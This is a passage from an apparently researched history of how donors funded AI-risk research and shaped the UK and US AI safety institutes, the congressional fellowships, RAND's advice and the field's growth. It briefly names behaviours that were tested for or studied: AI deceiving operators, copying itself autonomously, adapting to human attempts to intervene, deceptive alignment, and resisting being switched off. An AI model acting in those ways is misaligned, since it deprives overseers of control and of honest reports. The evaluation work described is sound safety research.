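On the second day the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave it three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and sharing information among governments, companies and the public. The institute could not stop a company from releasing a system. Technology secretary Michelle Donelan confirmed that it was not a regulator in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023).

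Michelle Donelan's foreword to the founding paper quoted I. J. Good, who had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, on why science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously. She also promised to move the discussion from "the speculative and philosophical" to the scientific and empirical. Much of the work that early donors had paid for was speculative and philosophical, and her promise implied that such work was not enough.

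### The American order and institute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to develop standards for testing AI and required companies building the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. On 1 November the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced an AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

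| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First money | £100 million for the original taskforce | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 |
| Early staff | 23 technical researchers by early 2024, with plans for 50 to 60 | A director and a chief technology officer, both already in federal service |
| Main tasks | Testing advanced systems, safety research, sharing information | Standards for safety and testing, places for researchers to test systems, ways to authenticate AI-generated content |

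The British staff figures come from the AI Safety Institute's progress report of early 2024. The government also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The American figure comes from Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First Of Its Kind Funding*.

Open Philanthropy gave one think tank more in 2023 than the American institute's first budget. The RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that often works for the US government, received $5.5 million in April and, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023), a further $10.5 million in October.

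Britain's £100 million was about twice Open Philanthropy's estimated spending on AI safety in 2024, but the government had announced the money for a programme that went beyond safety. When the institute took over the taskforce's safety work, the work on public services and British industry stayed in the department.

### What the grantees supplied

In September 2023 Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had received funding from Open Philanthropy, joined the taskforce's advisory board, alongside Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He also commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. In 2024 he moved to the American institute. A hostile Daily Beast article, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, reported that officials were fast-tracking his appointment. It highlighted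 his view that AI might well wipe out humanity.

The taskforce also hired researchers with experience at Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre and the Center for AI Safety, both funded by Open Philanthropy. Others had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft. The research director, Yarin Gal, led a machine-learning group at Oxford, and Jade Leung, who joined in October, had run OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI. Donors had helped train part of the team, but much of it had trained at companies and in ordinary university departments.

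The transfer of methods is easier to follow. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing group, had examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning whether a model could copy itself to other computers, obtain what it needed to keep running and cope with obstacles. In September the taskforce announced that it would work closely with ARC Evals before the summit. Two months later, the institute's list of abilities to test for included deceiving operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. The last resembles the off-switch problem that Russell's group had studied with Musk's money.

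By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). At least four had received money from the donors described here. Open Philanthropy had supported the Center for AI Safety, RAND and the parent of ARC Evals, while Jaan Tallinn had given to Faculty and invested in it. Faculty's chief executive had welcomed the £100 million in the government's press release, and the company later won a contract from the taskforce (*Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, Vigilance Security Magazine). Other partners, such as the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, were specialists that a government might have hired anyway.

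Another new partner, Apollo Research, worked with the taskforce on loss of control. It studied deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its builders' goals while pursuing others. DARPA's earlier reliability programmes had not covered this problem, so government was taking up a subject that had developed mainly outside it.

The influence of written advice is harder to trace. GovAI, the governance group that began at Bostrom's Oxford institute, surveyed experts on how AI companies should manage risks and reported that it had shared the results widely with British and European policymakers, but that does not establish that they used them. The evidence about RAND's advice to the White House is better because RAND's critics collected it.

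### Why governments acted when they did

The launch of ChatGPT can explain why the two institutes opened when they did. Donors had been paying for this research for 18 years by then, so their money cannot account for the timing. Donelan called the launch "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957, and the April press release presented the taskforce as a way for Britain to compete in the technology behind ChatGPT.

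The open letters of 2023 were another influence. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March, and the Center for AI Safety warned about extinction in May. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* linked public concern about the pause letter to the debate around the new body. The government had announced the taskforce earlier in March, before that letter appeared, so the letters did not lead to its creation, though they may have helped to turn it towards safety.

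Companies also wanted a say. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million lobbying the US federal government on all subjects in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Technology executives told senators in 2023 that they supported regulation, but critics doubted their sincerity. Leading AI companies also promised the British taskforce early access to their models. They probably found a voluntary testing body with no power to block a release easier to accept than a regulator.

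These causes are partly connected to the donors, who had helped to fund OpenAI and both groups behind the letters. But a government frightened by ChatGPT could have responded in many ways, such as regulating bias or buying more computers. The grantees had more influence on how governments responded than on whether they did, because they had tests and trained researchers ready when ministers wanted them.

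### The congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security, and on two congressional committees helping to write AI rules.

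The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to lend people to the government and keep paying them. Critics objected that the fellows were directing policymakers' attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain AI companies immediately. Some also saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

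Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules for it.

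Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work entirely to the offices that host them. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats. A person close to the organisation said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and several had published criticisms of its apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Horizon's reply answers the charge that it gave fellows orders, but not fully the worry about influence, because a funder can also influence Congress by choosing which kind of expert it gets for free. Horizon's profiles of its fellows describe one "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the Commerce Department. These controls limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many supporters of AI-risk research favour them, but so do many people in national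 security who have no connection with the donors.

The American institute's first budget is a good test of how much the fellows mattered. Senators Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked for the initial $10 million in January 2024, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). Politico had named the first three as hosts of funded fellows. The fellows may have influenced the request, but senators who take an interest in AI are also the most likely to accept an AI fellow and to support an AI institute.

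The House Science Committee also had a fellow, but its leaders still criticized AI safety research. In December 2023 its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led a letter asking NIST how the new institute would choose outside groups to fund. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported their concern that such groups might not be open about their research. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* described their complaint that the field suffered from "self-referential findings" and a "lack of rigorous critique".

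### RAND and the executive order

Politico's second article, in December 2023, was about RAND's role in Biden's executive order. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the article linked RAND's influence on the order's reporting requirements to Open Philanthropy's money and to effective altruism. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, replied that RAND exists to study important subjects and share what it learns.

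Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave the details in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety, while RAND's spokesperson said they had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress in September 2023. Alstott's team was also one of the British taskforce's partners, so the same small group was advising both governments within weeks of each other.

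Cruz's letter is partisan. He wrote it mainly to argue that the order would let the government censor Americans, and he wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. But RAND's leaders did not deny that RAND had influenced the order. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which is consistent with his earlier statement if his staff did the work.

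It is less clear that Open Philanthropy's money was responsible. RAND had advised the US government for decades and did not need a donor's help to meet with the White House, but the money could change what RAND discussed there. Matheny used the $5.5 million gift to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund to supply information that policymakers needed. Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run the Singularity Institute, recommended the gift.

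Matheny had ties to several of the donors' projects. He was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown policy institute, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy there. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the controls on chip exports to China. Matheny later joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

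Cruz argued in 2024 that fellows on such arrangements might be shaping policy for their funders' benefit, and named Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. His case differs from that of the congressional fellows because the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The charity could still profit from the stake, though he no longer could personally.

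These documents show a funder paying for the research, for the think tanks that turned it into proposals, and for some of the staff who received the proposals. None of them shows a donor telling an official what to write, but Reich's warning about a "plutocratic force" applies to an arrangement like this even if everyone involved is honest.

### Why adoption is weak evidence

Adoption by government can count as the public's judgment of an experiment only if officials would have rejected a bad one. Even bad research is much more likely to be adopted when the people who ran the experiment also brief the officials, draft the rules and take jobs in the new agency.

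In an invented example, half of all privately funded research programmes are sound. Officials who judge them independently adopt 80 percent of the sound programmes and 20 percent of the unsound ones, so 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent, of adopted programmes are sound. If every programme also pays for advocates and advisers, officials might adopt 90 percent of the sound programmes and 70 percent of the unsound ones. Then only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 percent, of adopted programmes would be sound. Because that is close to the 50 percent among all programmes, government adoption would be almost no evidence of a programme's quality.

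The advocates in this example need not be dishonest, since most will believe in their research whether or not it is good. Hogarth thanked people who, without his knowledge, had been urging researchers to join the taskforce and "fighting for us in private". Their help may have improved the taskforce, but it also meant the field was helping to assemble the body that would judge its ideas.

The donors' connections to the specialists whom governments hired do not prove capture, because similar connections would be expected in any new science. A government that employs one specialist has to hire from the few places that train them, and a funder that created those places will be connected with most of the candidates. The connections are not evidence that the research was sound either, because a government in a hurry would have hired the same people whether or not it was.

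Some of the evidence from 2023 is more independent. The reviewers of Britain's discussion paper included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. But the reviewers only commented on the paper, and the government stated that it did not represent their views. A published review of the evaluation methods by scientists with no stake in the field would be stronger evidence, and Lucas and Lofgren found roughly this missing. Successful predictions would be better still. It would hardly matter who had paid for a test of dangerous abilities if models that failed it went on to cause the kind of harm it was meant to predict and models that passed did not.

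It would also help to know whether people whom the donors had not persuaded adopted the same tests. Examples would be governments without funded fellows or advisers, and officials who kept the tests after the politicians who had introduced them lost power. Grantees' support for an institute is no substitute for this evidence. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, was one of the groups leading an appeal in April 2024 in which more than 80 organisations asked Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

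### The institutes under new governments

Both countries changed government within 15 months of the summit. In Britain, Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the institute, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would shift its focus from bias and misinformation to cyberattacks, fraud and AI-assisted biological weapons, according to Longterm Wiki. The institute also formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

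By 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them. A different party had kept the institute and moved it closer to the centre of government, which is quite strong evidence that the government's interest in the subject lasted. Most of the subjects that Kyle played down had not been priorities for the AI-risk donors.

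The American version was more fragile. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety."

A year later Trump signed his own order, which asks AI developers to share models with the government voluntarily. In a note to clients, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte called the order a notable change in the administration's position. Fortune (2026) reported the order alongside Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos model to trusted partners and concern about security flaws in the world's software.

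Trump's order is better evidence than Biden's that government testing has value, because it came from an administration that had cancelled Biden's policy and had little reason to please the same donors. The administration cited national security, which was also why DARPA had paid for research on deceiving AI systems in 2019. But the order is only partly independent evidence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, and since it is voluntary, each can decide how much the government tests.

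## How much the money changed: totals, concentration and what might have happened anyway

In April 2023 Britain committed £100 million to its AI taskforce, about as much as donors, companies and universities spent on AI-risk research in all of 2023. That spending was less than $2 million in 2014. Donors paid for most of the growth in between, but some of the research would have happened without them.

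### Annual spending

The figures for 2014 to 2017 come from AI Impacts, whose narrow definition excluded mainstream computer science and DARPA's reliability programmes. The later estimates come from other sources and use different methods, so the table gives only a rough idea of growth after 2017.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Organisations explicitly working on the risk from superintelligence, including companies |
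| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as forecast that February |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Donors linked with effective altruism |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | All work on reducing AI risk, as estimated by the philosopher Toby Ord |
| 2023 | About $125 million | Grants, company safety teams and academic research |

In 2014 almost all work on AI risk took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two years later more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme on it.

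AI Impacts tried to record money in the year when researchers did the work, which can be long after a donor announces a grant. Because universities take months to process a grant, it assumed that the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition spent none of their roughly $6.7 million that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Recording the full amount in 2015 would raise that year's total to about $10 million and cut the 2016 total to about $4.1 million, so the field would appear to shrink by more than half instead of doubling.

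The company figures are guesses that AI Impacts made by estimating how many people worked on safety and allowing $300,000 for each, including computing. At the end of 2016, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. A researcher who left a poorly funded charity for OpenAI could cost ten times as much to employ while doing the same work. Several important researchers made moves like this in 2016, so part of that year's growth in spending came from higher pay.

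The 2023 total is a sum of separate estimates. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. Companies spent perhaps $32 million on their safety teams, though the figure could be anywhere from $19 million to $54 million. Academic research, including the National Science Foundation's joint programme with Open Philanthropy, adds about $11 million, and small donors add about $2 million. Some money is counted twice, because Open Philanthropy also gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and the National Science Foundation. Unlike the early series, these figures count each grant in full in the year it was awarded, so Open Philanthropy's five-year grant of more than $11 million to Stuart Russell's centre falls entirely in 2021.

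Estimates for 2024 differ even more. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. The main funders' known grants for 2024 add up to only about $111 million. Coefficient Giving may have used a broader category, and it knows of grants that are not public. On either figure, AI risk received far less than climate change, but a dollar estimate of the gap in funding could be several times too high or too low.

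### Gifts to AI in general

Most rich people who gave to AI in these years wanted to advance it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted publicly announced gifts by nine donors from 2015 to October 2018. The financier Stephen Schwarzman gave 60 percent of the total in one gift of $350 million to MIT, mainly for a new college of computing. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave his own institute $125 million for research on giving machines common sense.

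Elon Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute was the only gift on the list clearly aimed at AI risk, and it made up 1.7 percent of the total. Donors gave nearly twice as much, about $18 million, to study the ethics of AI and its effects on business and society.

The list omits Open Philanthropy, which by then had given a total of about $41 million to OpenAI, Russell's centre, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Including those grants would raise the share for AI risk to about 8 percent, although OpenAI was also building AI. Even so, philanthropists as a group put most of their AI money into a subject that companies and governments were already funding heavily. The few who paid for AI-risk research were unusual among donors, so their giving is poor evidence of what philanthropists generally do.

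### Dependence on a few people

Open Philanthropy provided 57 percent of the $80 million that the three main grantmakers gave in 2023, and 37 percent of the wider total of $125 million. Together, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund provided 95 percent of the $80 million and 61 percent of the $125 million. Tallinn himself contributed somewhat less than his fund gave, because the Future of Life Institute paid for some of the fund's grants that year.

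Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of the funders' shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is 2.1 for the three grantmakers. Rob Reich's discovery argument depends on many foundations backing different hunches. A field with the equivalent of two funders offers little of that variety, even if one of them delegates its choices, as Tallinn does.

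The field also depended on individual employees at its funders. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had only one grantmaker, Ajeya Cotra, working mainly on technical safety. It did not have the staff to assess every plausible application, so it could fail to fund a good project.

Concentration has probably increased since then. Coefficient Giving's public AI-risk grants reached about $400 million in 2025, roughly 70 percent of what the main funders gave. It tells other donors that it can usually find projects where their money would be two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars it spends on AI safety for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has a reason to be optimistic because it wants to attract those donors, but if it is right, good projects go unfunded even when the field's biggest donor has plenty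 left to give.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have found another very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI.

The fund was designed to make grants quickly. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Its staff checked their choices mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually replied within 72 hours. Regrantors picked 60 of the 76 AI grants, but the fund did not publish a list of regrantors. It also held an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and funded 69 of them.

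By August the fund had given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million, about 70 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and apologised for "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

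Some recipients never got the money they had been counting on. Others tried to return grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

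Reich expects foundations to take long risks because an endowment protects them from markets. The Future Fund had no such protection, since it depended on a company less than four years old. Its staff had thought hard about how to choose recipients quickly, but the greatest danger to those recipients came from the donor. The loss also changed what the field lacked most. In late 2021 Tallinn's fund had trouble finding enough good projects, but by mid-2023 people who made grants for technical safety research said they had more good projects than they could fund.

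### Vitalik Buterin's gift

Contributions to the Future of Life Institute rose from $482,000 in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021, according to tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Nearly all of the 2021 total was a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created Ethereum. The institute spent $16.1 million that year.

A gift of cryptocurrency is worth only what the recipient can sell it for. The institute reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022, together almost a third of the contributions. In 2022 it reported expenses of $379 million, of which only about $2 million went on salaries. It still describes part of the gift as an endowment but had only $5.1 million in net assets at the end of 2024, so it probably transferred most of the money to another organisation.

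The Future of Life Institute received $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and spent $17 million, covering the difference from its endowment, according to its *Finances* for that year. Its *Finances* for 2025 show spending of $46.2 million, more than half of it in grants to other charities. The gift was still supporting a steady programme years later, so adding $670 million to the field's spending for 2021 would be misleading.

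Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in the institute's decisions. A board of five, including Tallinn, makes them. This protects the institute if Buterin changes his mind. It also means the institute can ignore other donors, and in 2023 it was free to call for a pause in AI development, which the companies rejected. Critics of foundations would say that five people now control a fortune without answering to voters, customers or the donor.

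Also in 2021, an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI $15.6 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's grants to it combined. Buterin gave it another $4 million. Tallinn holds most of his wealth in cryptocurrency too, so the field's main donors besides Open Philanthropy, though apparently independent, tended to become richer and poorer at the same time.

### Whether the field would have grown anyway

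Donors may have paid for work that would soon have begun without them. Machine learning improved quickly after 2012, and people were bound to ask whether the new systems were safe. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the question to a wide audience in 2014. Companies then began hiring safety researchers, partly because they needed products that behaved as intended.

The timing gives this explanation some support. Spending on the field almost doubled in 2015, before the winners of the Future of Life Institute's competition had spent much of their grants. According to AI Impacts, most of the increase came from MIRI's growth and the first researchers in industry. But donors funded MIRI and had helped start the institute where Bostrom wrote his book. He might have written a similar book in another university post.

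By the end of 2016, the Future of Life Institute had listed 43 papers by grant recipients, but there is no count of how many the same people would have written without grants. Looking at who wrote the most influential papers, and who had paid them before, is more useful than counting papers.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) turned broad worries into practical research topics, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when nobody has told it that vases matter. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Three of them had links to the 2015 grant competition, although the paper looks like company work. Paul Christiano had won a small grant, and so had Percy Liang, Jacob Steinhardt's doctoral supervisor. Dario Amodei, the lead author, had helped Open Philanthropy assess applications.

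In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the machine then trains to score well on those predictions. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to define in code. Companies later used the method to train chatbots to follow instructions.

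This method had obvious commercial value, so somebody would probably have developed it within a few years. But its origins were partly philanthropic. OpenAI was a charity funded by donations in 2017, though AI Impacts counted it as part of industry. Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, had both advised Open Philanthropy.

DeepMind's safety team also included people with ties to the donors. The Future of Life Institute's tax returns list Viktoriya Krakovna as its secretary from 2014. She joined DeepMind and in November 2017 co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple test environments for unsafe behaviour. AI Impacts reported that several of the researchers who strengthened DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016 had come from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute. Without donors, the companies would have had fewer experienced people to hire.

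These links do not prove that grants caused the papers. The authors were talented machine-learning researchers with well-paid alternatives, and some had become interested in safety before anyone paid them to study it. Donors probably made less difference to methods that companies needed for their products than to research on machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, since no customer in 2016 was asking for protection against such machines.

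### How many years sooner

A rough calculation can express these judgements in years. About 20 people worked full time on technical AI safety at the end of 2016, and about 300 in September 2022. These loose estimates imply that the field doubled every 1.47 years.

MIRI employed seven of the 20, companies employed about five, and the other eight or so were mostly at universities. If, without donors, MIRI's researchers and a third of those eight had done something else, the field would have had about half as many people. The one-third comes from Daniel Dewey's judgement that about a third of the 2015 grants clearly served their purpose. The field would have been three-quarters smaller if all 15 people outside the companies had been missing, but perhaps only a quarter smaller if companies or universities had employed many of them anyway.

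If a share *s* of the field is missing and the rest doubles every *d* years, the field reaches any given size *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *s*)) years late. With half the people missing, the field needs one extra doubling, which takes about a year and a half. But donors also paid for fellowships and training, so growth might have been slower without them. The last column assumes a slower doubling, every two years.

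| Share of the 2016 field missing without donors | Delay in reaching 300 people, same growth | Delay with slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.6 years | 2.9 years |
| One half | 1.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Three quarters | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |

The longest delays are unlikely because companies and governments would have started hiring safety researchers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, whatever donors had done. A smaller field would then have begun to catch up. A delay of one to three years is most plausible. In the middle case, about 150 people rather than 300 would have been working on technical safety when ministers suddenly wanted advice.

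The answer is sensitive to the starting point. If 40 people were already working on the subject in 2016, the field doubled only about every two years, and each delay in the middle column grows by about a third. The calculation counts people but doesn't measure the quality of their research, and it leaves out policy work, where donors had fewer company teams to compete with. It also treats donors as a group, but a single donor made less difference because others might have replaced the missing money. If the donors' investments in AI companies brought powerful AI forward by two years, the donors may have cancelled the time they gained.

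### The charge that donors narrowed the agenda

Some critics think donors did change the field, but for the worse. They describe a closed community that recruits through its own career advisers, publishes on its own forums, rewards members with prizes and supplies experts to companies and governments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own system outside universities avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Public reviewers and rival departments can be slow and conservative, but they also point out researchers' mistakes.

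Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the ideas themselves. In their paper, they trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and link those movements to Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the paper's target as organisations that want to build such a machine and imagine that it will be "safe". Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test a system meant to do everything, and want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead.

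The historical argument cannot show that the research is mistaken. For example, the validity of Russell's proof that an uncertain robot may leave its off switch alone does not depend on what transhumanists believed. The point about testing is harder to dismiss, because Amodei made a similar one to Tallinn in 2011, when he said that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to real systems. Donors funded work on those ideas for years before there was anything to test them on.

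A more common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and they remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi concludes in a University of Zurich summary that public debate should not be "either-or".

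This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about institutions. Readers can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a senator's office has limited staff and a doctoral student writes one thesis, so work on one issue can displace work on another. The congressional fellows described earlier are therefore a better reason for concern than newspaper headlines. The funding evidence from before 2019 favours the donors, because the Chronicle's list shows more money for ethics and social effects than for AI risk.

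The early agenda was narrow by the field's own standards. In 2014 half of it was MIRI's mathematical programme, which paid little attention to deep learning, and the rest was mostly work on long-term strategy at Bostrom's institute. The number of approaches grew unevenly as more donors arrived. In 2016 total spending doubled while budgets for strategy rose only about 20 percent, although Holden Karnofsky had named policy expertise as one of the field's main shortages. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics still rarely write papers together.

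In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose counting as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think it was a mistake to define the field by future catastrophes, because work on bias, privacy and misinformation has much in common with the rest of the field. Under their definition, the field would be larger and older, and a handful of donors would have paid for a much smaller share of it. Those donors look like pioneers under the narrower definition, which critics accuse them of imposing.

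### One success among how many?

Few people would write about the donors of 2005 if AI had stalled. Choosing a case because it turned out to be important makes the people who backed it look wise, even if they were only lucky. A fairer test would be to list every neglected cause a group of donors supported and count how many the public later took up.

At an event in December 2010, Peter Thiel promoted eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute and a group that wanted to found independent cities at sea, which nobody has yet done. If each of the eight had a 10 percent chance of looking far-sighted fifteen years later, independently of the others, the probability that at least one would is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 57 percent. On these assumptions, a donor with no special insight who backed all eight would probably have a success to point to.

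Funders' own histories rarely include the grants that achieved nothing. Coefficient Giving makes its case to new donors with examples of what its grants have achieved over ten years. These examples can show that philanthropy sometimes works, but a donor deciding whether to make similar grants also needs to know how many of them achieved nothing. Tallinn's published grant lists are more useful for this because they include projects on meditation and self-governing cities as well as AI.

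Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 case studies of young fields, written for Open Philanthropy, covered both successes and failures. Bioethics and American geriatrics grew into established professions with the help of conferences, fellowships and academic centres. Cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, the attempt to build machines atom by atom, failed to do the same, partly because their advocates alienated scientists in neighbouring fields. In 2005 AI-risk research was more like the two failures, with a few devoted supporters, some money from futurists and poor relations with the profession its supporters wanted to influence.

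The Puerto Rico conference and Russell's centre helped AI-risk research avoid that fate, which counts in the donors' favour. But the comparison also supports the rival explanation. Molecular nanotechnology had enthusiasts and warnings of catastrophe too, but nobody managed to build its machines, so governments never set up institutes to test them.
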